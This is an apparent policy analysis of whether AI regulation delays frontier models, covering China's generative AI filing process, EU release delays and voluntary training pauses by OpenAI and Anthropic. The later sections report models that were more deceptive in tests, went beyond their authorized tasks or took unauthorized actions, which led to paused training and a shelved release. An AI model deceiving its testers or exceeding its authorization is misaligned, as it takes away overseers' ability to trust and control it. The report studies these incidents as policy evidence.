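2. For the large-model filing, the developer prepares a security self-assessment, a user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
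3. The provincial office of the CAC receives test accounts, and officials or outside agencies question the model. If they dislike the answers, the developer adjusts the model and tries again.
4. The province recommends the model to the national authorities. A Mercedes-Benz voice assistant went through this stage in 2025, and several national bodies reviewed it, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).
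5. The developer receives a filing number, which it must display in the product.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out how to do the security assessment. It took effect in November 2025.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
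| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it avoids all 31 risks on the standard's list. Eight concern prohibited content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list doesn't include loss of control or help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the main risks the US and EU laws address.

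A model can't pass by refusing every political question, because some of the questions it should answer are about China's political system, history and national heroes. The developer therefore has to train it to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

The tests need not take long. A text-only model requires manual checks of at least 4,000 pieces of training data and 1,600 answers. At two minutes each, that is about 187 hours, or less than a week for five people. Repeated rounds of adjustment and queues at the regulator are more likely to cause long waits.

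DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the standard, so the leading developers can probably meet its pass marks. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### Approvals and waiting times

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had approved 1,245 generative AI services by the end of October 2026, according to its latest notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total at the end of 2025 was 748, including 446 added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Subtracting the 2025 total from the October figure gives 497 approvals in the first ten months of 2026.

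| Period | New approvals | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to December 2024 | 302 | 18 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 50 |

China granted more than 40 of its first 302 approvals in the first six months, as The Decoder's *China's AI boom continues as 40 new models clear regulatory hurdles* reported, and had granted about 190 by August 2024. Approvals also accelerated during 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reported 48 in January and February, and there were 133 in September and October.

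These are counts of services, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions against reading them as counts of models or companies. Subsidies may also have raised the totals. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) for each registered algorithm.

The only official figure for waiting times comes from Beijing. In February 2026 the city said that one-to-one guidance had cut its average filing time from four months to two (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). The announcement doesn't specify when the filing period begins. If it begins when officials accept a complete application, the figure excludes the weeks a company spends preparing documents and retraining its model. City officials were also promoting their own service. Developers in other provinces may wait longer.

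Accounts from developers and lawyers are older and less exact. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the tests took months and involved trial and error. One lawyer interviewed that year said the CAC was struggling to keep up with applications and was considering full reviews for high-risk models only. Another pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and reapply. Some companies may keep reapplying for a long time, and the CAC's statistics don't include them because it publishes only successful filings.

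Waits have probably shortened, at least in Beijing, but no one has independently confirmed this. Approvals could have risen because reviews got faster or because more companies applied. In a steady queue, the number of pending applications equals monthly approvals multiplied by the average wait in months. At 50 approvals a month, a two-month wait implies about 100 pending applications and a four-month wait about 200. The CAC doesn't publish the number pending, so outsiders can't use this formula to check Beijing's claim.

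A missing approval can also hurt a company before launch. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) advises AI start-ups to check their filings before seeking investment, because gaps in compliance can hold up a deal. For foreign companies, filing can affect the design of the model and where they host it, as well as the launch schedule, according to Sabio, in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*

### Did the leading developers have to wait?

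| Developer | Approval or review | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Among the first approvals, in late August 2023 | Announced its chatbot ERNIE Bot in March 2023 and opened it fully to the public after approval |
| Alibaba | In the first group of approved developers in 2023 | Published the weights of Qwen-7B on 3 August 2023 |
| DeepSeek | First algorithm filing listed in June 2024; large-model filing complete by March 2025 | Published its first model weights in November 2023; launched its best-known model in January 2025 |
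| Moonshot AI | Under CAC review by July 2024 | Launched Kimi K2 and published its weights on 11 July 2025 |

Baidu announced ERNIE Bot in March 2023, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* timeline, and fully launched it more than five months later. But the government published draft rules only in April, and the final rules took effect on 15 August. Baidu and seven other organizations launched their services about two weeks after that, according to Asian Legal Business. Most of the delay was therefore a wait for the rules to take effect, which a company applying today wouldn't face.

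DeepSeek's algorithm filing appeared seven months before its January 2025 launch, but that filing was easier than the large-model filing. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) confirms that the company had completed the large-model filing by the end of March. These dates don't show whether it did so before the launch.

A developer can release a model's weights worldwide while its Chinese chatbot is still under review, because the Measures regulate services to the mainland public and don't mention publishing weights on their own. DeepSeek was publishing weights seven months before its first listed filing, and Alibaba released Qwen-7B before the Measures took effect. Open weights are an important route to users, since Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to an official quoted in Global Times'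 *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026).

For the same reason, companies can legally launch a service abroad first. Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that companies might do this while waiting for approval, but didn't name any that had.

Later versions seem to face little or no official wait. The standard requires developers to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but doesn't require a new official review. Developers must report changes to the information they filed within ten working days. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded only one changed filing, although it had approved 1,112 services. Chinese companies almost certainly updated more than one model in that time, so most updates probably went out under existing filings. Some may have appeared as new services instead.

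If developers can release updates without waiting for new approval, the average delay per release shrinks with each update. A company that waits 120 days for its first approval, then releases 11 updates without waiting, has an average delay of ten days per release. A US law that required a new review for every major model could cause much more delay, even if each review were shorter than China's.

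### Does China show that licensing is harmful, or harmless?

A company launching a chatbot in China needs an approval that no US statute requires. Opponents of US rules often argue that China will take the lead if American companies have to slow down, but this argument is wrong if it assumes that China has no rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and describes how supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made a similar case in Congress.

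A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Chinese rules don't restrict training or internal use, so a US law that delayed either would impose a burden that Chinese rivals don't face. It would matter more whether the US law applied before or after public release than whether both countries had "licensing".

Other critics use China as evidence that approval slows innovation. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) points out that China had registered only 546 AI models by March 2024, including 70 large language models, while Hugging Face hosted more than 500,000 open-source ones. The comparison is weak evidence of delay because Hugging Face's total includes many variants that nobody intended to turn into a public service, and Chinese developers don't need approval to experiment with models privately.

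Supporters of licensing can point out that Chinese developers have stayed roughly six months behind the US frontier despite the approval system. Rapid progress is therefore possible under approval, but the gap might have been smaller without it.

Chip shortages make the effect of the approval system hard to isolate. US export controls began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, ten months before the Measures took effect. A slowdown after 2023 could come from either cause, and blaming it all on approval would exaggerate the harm.

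Distillation has the opposite effect because it helps Chinese developers catch up, which could hide a delay caused by approval. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation on an industrial scale, according to Merits & Tree. IFP estimates that distillation should cut the US lead from 13 months to about 6.5. Epoch AI measured an average lead of seven months, which leaves only about half a month for approval to explain. But an error of one month in either figure would be larger than that.

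China's focus on controlling content also limits the comparison. The CAC had only a marginal role in China's earlier national AI plan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and gained influence as generative AI made online content a bigger concern. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (carvao, 2026) similarly stresses that information control is central to the Chinese system, while US testing concentrates on national security and cyberattacks. A developer can often correct an unacceptable political answer with more fine-tuning. A model that has shown it can help build a weapon may be much harder to make safe, and publishing its weights might be unsafe even with good filters.

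Delay also harms Chinese companies less at home. Article 20 of the Measures lets regulators block foreign services that don't comply, so a Chinese developer waiting for approval is partly protected from US competitors. An American company waiting for a licence could lose customers to any rival that was already approved.

Beijing's shorter waits could provide a better test. Moonshot and Z.ai are based there, while DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou, and all four face US chip controls. If, once filing times fell in Beijing, the companies there began launching new services sooner and the Hangzhou companies did not, that would be evidence that approval had been slowing them. Nobody appears to have made this comparison. It would detect only a large effect, because each city has only a few leading developers.

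## Have European rules delayed frontier models?

European rules have sometimes made Europeans wait for new models. Data protection law caused most of these delays, and researchers have found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. The main source is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

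### What GovAI found

The researchers compared each model's availability in the EU and the UK with its US release, and counted the cases where it arrived later or not at all. They then used public sources to judge the most likely primary cause of each case. They call these judgements tentative and accept that other causes may have contributed.

| Measure | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
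| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to a model that ranked first on Epoch AI's index | 71 days, for one web app | None |

These shares equal about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. They add up to nearly all of the study's 68 cases, so a model that was late in both places seems to count twice.

GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation. Another nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. If the 82% share also holds for the EU alone, regulation delayed or blocked about 9% of releases there. Even if GovAI wrongly blamed regulation in 14 of the 56 cases, it would still be the main cause of 62% of the 68 cases.

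The percentages count short delays the same as permanent absences, and minor models the same as flagships. If every affected release had reached the EU 71 days late, the average delay across all 375 releases would be about eight days. The best models rarely arrived late. The 71-day delay was for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and it affected only users of the company's web app. European developers could build on the model through its API as soon as American developers could.

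The main legal obstacle was the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), particularly where companies trained models on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text models. The UK kept a very similar law after leaving the EU, so the wording of the law probably doesn't explain the EU's higher rate. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are stricter enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. The dataset begins in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect, so it can't be used to compare releases before and after the law.

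Delays became less common over time. GovAI suggests this is because companies built up their compliance teams and had more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators clarified the rules. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was late or missing in the EU or the UK. At the dataset's average pace, companies would release about 20 models in five months. If each had an 11% chance of delay, the chance of seeing no delays would be about 10%. Companies now release models much faster, so 40 releases is plausible, and the chance would then be about 1%. The improvement is therefore probably real, although five months is a short period.

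*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, who wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules. The European Parliament was already considering the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to make data rules more workable for AI developers.

### The AI Act's first months of enforcement

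GovAI's finding about the AI Act covers only the last ten months of an eight-year dataset, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied but the European Commission could not yet enforce them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that GovAI's researchers warned that enforcement might create new barriers.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it and fine its provider, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

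The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

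Answering these requests takes staff time, but a company can keep selling its models while it prepares its answers. Developers also launched models without completing all the required paperwork. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had assessed 39 training-data summaries and found another 20 missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Many of the published summaries left out basic details, such as which version of a common web archive the developer had used. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* also criticizes large developers for avoiding the duty. As with SB 53, weak enforcement may be limiting the work developers put into compliance, so the lack of visible delays doesn't prove that full compliance is quick.

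### Products that reached Europe late

The clearest European delays since August involve AI assistants, not the models behind them. On 29 September OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that work continuously for a user, on two of its more expensive plans. Europeans on the Pro plan got them 64 days later, on 2 December, according to *OpenAI Dots* (Schock, 2026). The same day, OpenAI opened Dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide, so Europeans on that plan waited no longer than Americans.

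Two competing assistants, Meta's Muse and Anthropic's Claude Duet, had not reached European consumers by 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and Anthropic released Claude Duet as a research preview on 21 October. In Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026), Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an antitrust think tank, attributed late launches like these to the EU's strict technology laws. Those laws cover data protection and competition as well as AI, so his explanation doesn't single out the AI Act.

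Comparing the EU with the UK is a rough way to separate the causes, because the UK has a data protection law much like the EU's, but the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, do not apply there. Reports on four products help with this comparison: The Hindu's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain*, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out Operator to more countries* (2025), ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* and Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026).

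| Product | First launch | UK launch | EU launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent | January 2025 | 21 February 2025 | 13 March 2025 |
| Siri AI on iPhones | September 2026 | No extra wait | No date announced |
| Dots for Pro subscribers | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

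A law that applies only in the EU can't directly explain why British users waited for Sora and Dots. Data protection might explain it, or OpenAI might have treated Europe as one launch region. The second explanation also fits Operator, because OpenAI initially left out Switzerland, which belongs to neither the EU nor the European Economic Area. Siri AI is the only product in the table that was available at launch in Britain but not in the EU, which suggests that an EU law was the cause.

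Some limits on access had little to do with regulators. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new Pro subscribers because demand for GPT-6 Astra was straining its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*). Astra also lacked an EU data zone, which would have let European buyers keep their data inside the EU. Some companies want such a zone because of data protection law, so the law may have kept them from using a model that was already on sale.

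The US government also kept Europeans from new models in 2026. Its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide for 19 days in June. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a further wait of about three months. European rules are unlikely to be the main reason for that wait, because Anthropic was giving its strongest models only to selected partners and the June controls had barred all foreigners from them. GovAI had already suggested that US national security concerns might now restrict European access more than regulation does.

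### Do companies' explanations reveal the cause?

Meta had the highest rate of delays in GovAI's data, and its Llama models show how hard it can be to establish the cause of a delay. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. When the models came out that September, their licence gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, so they could not legally build on the models, though they could still use products that others had built with them.

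Regulators raised legal questions about Meta's plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts, and some took longer than others to decide. Arnal points out in *AI at Risk in the EU* that Britain quickly allowed Meta to train its model under broadly the same law. She concludes that complex and inconsistent implementation of the GDPR is holding companies back more than the law itself.

But the law alone doesn't explain Meta's decision. The GDPR protects personal data in text as well as in pictures, and Meta released a large text-only Llama in the EU in the same month as its announcement. Meta also gave its models away, so it could put pressure on regulators by announcing that it would withhold them, without losing much direct revenue. Meta may have been sincerely worried about the law and still have timed its complaint to influence regulators.

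Apple's dispute over Siri AI is easier to assess because the Commission answered in public. The DMA requires Apple to let competitors' products work with its devices. Apple objected that EU rules would give competing AI tools too much access to data on users' devices. A Commission spokesperson replied that nothing in the DMA stopped the launch and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to a Reuters report quoted in OSnews' *Once again, Apple blatantly lies about the EU’s DMA*. The spokesperson also said Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months instead of looking for a way to comply.

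Both accounts can be true. Apple would probably have launched Siri AI in the EU without the DMA, so in that sense the rule caused the delay. But the law allowed Apple to launch if it gave competitors similar access, and Apple chose not to. Apple was also requesting an exemption, which gave it a reason to emphasize what European users were missing. OSnews, which is strongly critical of Apple, notes that it said much less about withholding the same product from China.

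GovAI used public sources to assign causes, and much of the public information about a missed launch comes from the company itself. A company may prefer to blame a regulator rather than admit that its product isn't ready, which would make regulation's share look too high. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, reviewed delays that people attributed to different laws, citing the DMA for Apple, the GDPR for Meta and the AI Act for OpenAI. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were still nine months away at the time, so they could not yet have required OpenAI to wait, though it might have been preparing early.

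Stronger evidence would come from what companies do after a rule becomes clearer. If a company launches soon after regulators publish guidance, without getting an exemption, legal uncertainty probably contributed to the delay. If it keeps waiting, the delay probably has another cause, or the company dislikes what the rule requires.

### What release dates can't show

GovAI's data can show that Europeans got some models later than Americans, but not that development in the United States was delayed, because each model that launched late in Europe was already on sale to Americans.

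The comparison could also miss a delay that affects everyone. Suppose a model is ready to launch in the United States on day 0, but the European paperwork takes until day 14. If the company launches in the United States immediately, GovAI would record a 14-day European delay. If it holds the model back everywhere until day 14, GovAI would record none, although everyone has waited two weeks. Some of the fall in European delays could therefore come from companies holding back launches elsewhere until Europe is ready. They may also have finished the European work earlier, without delaying anyone.

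The AI Act could affect development more directly if it covers models that a company uses only internally. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that it sometimes may. If the Commission enforced that reading, a safety assessment could delay internal deployment, and that delay would not show up in release dates.

### Mistral and other European developers

All four companies in GovAI's dataset are American, so the study can't show whether European rules have held back European developers. The obvious one to examine is Mistral, a Paris company that builds general-purpose models. It can launch in the United States first, as its American competitors do, but it would lose customers in its home market by waiting to launch in Europe. Conflicting interpretations of data protection law may also be a bigger problem for a company whose staff and early customers are mostly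 in the EU.

The evidence from Mistral is mixed. In July 2025 its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone major parts of the AI Act for two years. That same month, Mistral agreed to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. According to AIAL, Mistral has since published separate training-data summaries for models in the same family, so it is doing at least some of the required work while continuing to release models.

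The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models probably didn't cause most of Mistral's gap with the frontier. US companies have built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023, and the duties began only in August 2025. Mistral might have prepared for them earlier, but that is unlikely to explain two years of trailing much richer competitors. The GDPR is harder to rule out because it was already in force when Mistral was founded in 2023. Mistral has also had less money and computing power than the leading US developers, and either shortage could make the effect of regulation hard to detect.

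The Commission is worried enough about Europe's position that it gathered developers, investors and researchers to advise on a European Frontier AI Initiative, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. That concern doesn't show that regulation caused the problem. A better test would be whether, after August 2025, Mistral fell further behind US developers with similar funding and computing power. The test would also have to account for how European rules can help Mistral. European companies have fewer American assistants to compete with while Muse and Claude Duet remain unavailable in Europe, and the interoperability rule that Apple opposes is meant to let competing assistants work on Apple's devices.

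## Does a later release slow development itself?

A rule that only delays public release probably slows development by much less than the length of the delay. In the meantime, the developer can use the finished model in its own research and start training the next one. Development slows more when a company stops training or keeps a new model from its own researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic both did some of this voluntarily in 2026, for periods ranging from two weeks to at least six. Their experience is the best available guide to how much a similar law would slow development.

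### What continues while the public waits

A release rule applies late in a model's development. By the time a company is ready to launch, it has finished pretraining, learned which methods worked and often started using the model internally.

In 2026, Anthropic's researchers were using unreleased models to speed up their work. METR studied the company's internal data from August to October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Three of the models it covered finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* All three were still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November. If a law had required a 30-day review before each public launch, the researchers could have kept using unreleased models during the review.

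OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra also affected release more clearly than development. The company had planned to launch the model in October. It dropped the plan on 28 September because the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Customers did not get the model, but OpenAI kept what it had learned from building it. A spokesperson said that more models were in development and would come out soon (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). The head of safety systems said OpenAI's bar was "extremely high" for models it ships to users. A model that falls short of that bar might still be acceptable for some internal work.

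### How a release delay can reach research

The most obvious way a later release could slow development is by reducing revenue, which AI companies use to buy computing power for the next model. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If, as a worst case, a 30-day release delay pushed a company's whole revenue curve back by 30 days, the company would earn about 17% less at any given time with tenfold annual growth, or about 10% less with 3.5-fold growth.

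The actual loss should be much smaller. Existing models keep earning money during the delay, and companies arrange much of their computing power well in advance. Investors can also cover a temporary shortfall in revenue. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to the Associated Press, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a six-week delay to its next model. The rise may have had other causes, but the delay evidently didn't deter investors.

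Holding a model back also frees computing power, because no customers are using it. A developer as short of chips as OpenAI was after launching GPT-6 Astra could run more experiments during a delay, which might even speed up its research for a few weeks.

The effect of losing user feedback is harder to estimate, and nobody appears to have measured how much a few weeks without public feedback delays the next model. Customers find faults that testers miss, but a developer can find many of a model's coding weaknesses by using it at work. Anthropic has about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. Their work gives it plenty of feedback on the skills most useful for building AI, but much less on how the model would perform in a hospital or a school.

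Taking staff away from research affects development more directly. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features. Those changes mainly affect what customers get, but Anthropic also gave security and safeguard work to pretraining researchers, who might otherwise have been improving the next model. The reassigned teams had to meet security targets before they could return to their old jobs. A legal review could have a similar effect if the people who train the models also had to answer the regulator's questions.

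### What the voluntary pauses cost

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their models took unauthorized actions during tests. Both companies restricted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. More holds followed in the autumn.

| Hold | What it affected | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Release | Almost a week |
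| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | No new date announced |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

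The 2025 delay was short because the test results were reassuring. Safety staff had worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make biological weapons, but concluded after further testing that it was less capable than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Amodei still described the decision to wait as painful because competitors were about to launch their own models.

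The 2026 pauses affected development more directly. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A two-week training pause delays the next model by at most two weeks if everything else continues, but OpenAI also said that a significant number of research tasks were still on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. The delay was therefore longer than two weeks for some projects and shorter for others.

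OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of a model's activity adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the model, though the figure varies widely between tasks. If a 60-day training run used half its computing power to generate the model's answers, and the monitoring had to use the same chips, the run would take about 66 days. With spare chips for the monitoring, it could still finish in 60.

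Safety research may also slow development by using computing power that could otherwise make models more capable. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety. According to Reporter.gr, Anthropic recently used about 6% of its research and development computing power for safety work. If all of that would otherwise have gone into making models more capable, and progress were proportional to computing power, a year's progress would take about 23 days longer. Both assumptions exaggerate the delay, because extra computing power usually brings diminishing returns and some safety research makes models more useful.

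Anthropic's six-week delay is the longest of these training holds whose length is known. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January and also postponed full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. He may extend it if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.

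Starting pretraining six weeks late may delay the resulting capabilities by less than six weeks, because researchers can improve their methods in the meantime. Suppose pretraining would have taken 90 days, but discoveries made during the delay let Anthropic reach the same capabilities with 10% less compute. On the same chips, the run would take 81 days, so Anthropic would reach them 33 days late instead of 42. An extension in January could easily cancel the nine-day saving.

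The companies' own descriptions are weak evidence of how much their pauses set them back. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. OpenAI and Anthropic also had reasons to publicise their caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that both were reportedly preparing to go public and seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety. Anthropic finished training two more models between August and October despite its summer pause. The pause may have delayed them by a few weeks, but a delay of many months seems unlikely.

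### Waiting before a new model helps build the next one

Release rules don't restrict internal use, so some proposals regulate it directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he wants Congress to impose a waiting period before a much stronger model can help develop future frontier models. The waiting period is part of a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, one of his five principles for legislation. He opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

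Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes a proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it started shaping its successor. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version for any newly trained model that advances the frontier. Safety research is exempt, and the company may lengthen the wait later.

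This kind of waiting period need not delay a launch. In principle, Anthropic could sell a model to the public while keeping it out of its own capability research. A law would have to specify whether competing developers who bought access must also wait, because otherwise they could use the model in their research before the company that made it could.

How much a wait slows development depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose it makes research s times as fast as the model that staff already use. During a wait of w days, they do work with the older model that would have taken w/s days with the new one, so the wait sets them back by w − w/s days, or w(1 − 1/s).

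| Days of development lost | s = 1.1 | s = 1.25 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 1.3 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 7 | 9.3 |
| 60-day wait | 5.5 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 75-day wait | 6.8 | 15 | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 90-day wait | 8.2 | 18 | 30 | 45 | 60 |

A 75-day wait to use a new model in research delays the next model by 15 days if the new model makes research 25% faster, and by 37.5 days if it doubles the speed. This assumes that staff keep working on the next model at their old pace during the wait, and that the speed of their research determines when it is ready. If the next model is already in a 60-day training run that nobody can shorten, much of the wait may cause no delay.

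The calculation also assumes that researchers would have used the new model fully from day 0. A company that needed 20 days for its own security checks before internal deployment would lose only 55 days of use during a 75-day wait. At s = 2, its development delay would be 27.5 days. The delay would be longer if the company moved researchers to safety work during the wait instead of letting them continue with the older model.

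These losses add up over successive models. If a developer built three models in a year, each requiring a 75-day wait, it would lose 45 days in total at s = 1.25 and 112.5 days at s = 2. The delay from a release review doesn't accumulate this way if research continues.

The wait would matter most if AI came close to automating research completely. Suppose the newest model works ten times as fast as the older one, and the next model would take 30 days to build with its help. During a 75-day wait, the older model could do only 7.5 days' worth of that work, leaving 22.5 days for the newest model. The total would be 97.5 days, more than three times as long as without the rule. Amodei's proposal is meant to slow development in this way, because AI that builds its own successors too quickly could leave people unable to understand or control the result.

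### How much faster does a new model make research?

METR's assessment is the best evidence for estimating s, but the doubling it found doesn't mean that s is 2. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, so the doubling combines the effects of several generations of AI models and everything else that changed. The waiting-period calculation uses only the effect of replacing one model with the next.

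METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the other 20% would have happened anyway, Anthropic's pace would have risen to 1.2 times its earlier level without the extra help from AI. It doubled instead, so AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.67. If one model had produced all of that increase, waiting 75 days for it would have delayed development by 30 days. If three successive models had contributed equally, s would be about 1.19 for each, and each 75-day wait would have delayed development by about 12 days.

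METR thinks the overall speed-up could plausibly be between 1.3 and 3. If the share is still 80% and all the AI improvement is again assigned to one model, a 75-day wait would delay development by 14 to 40 days. Each wait would delay development less if the improvement were spread over several models.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Most of the benchmark tasks have answers that are easy to check, so the results may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which makes the estimate hard for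 outsiders to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Employees' estimates are much higher. Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, those answers would imply s = 2 for a single change of model. METR treated them as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls and because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

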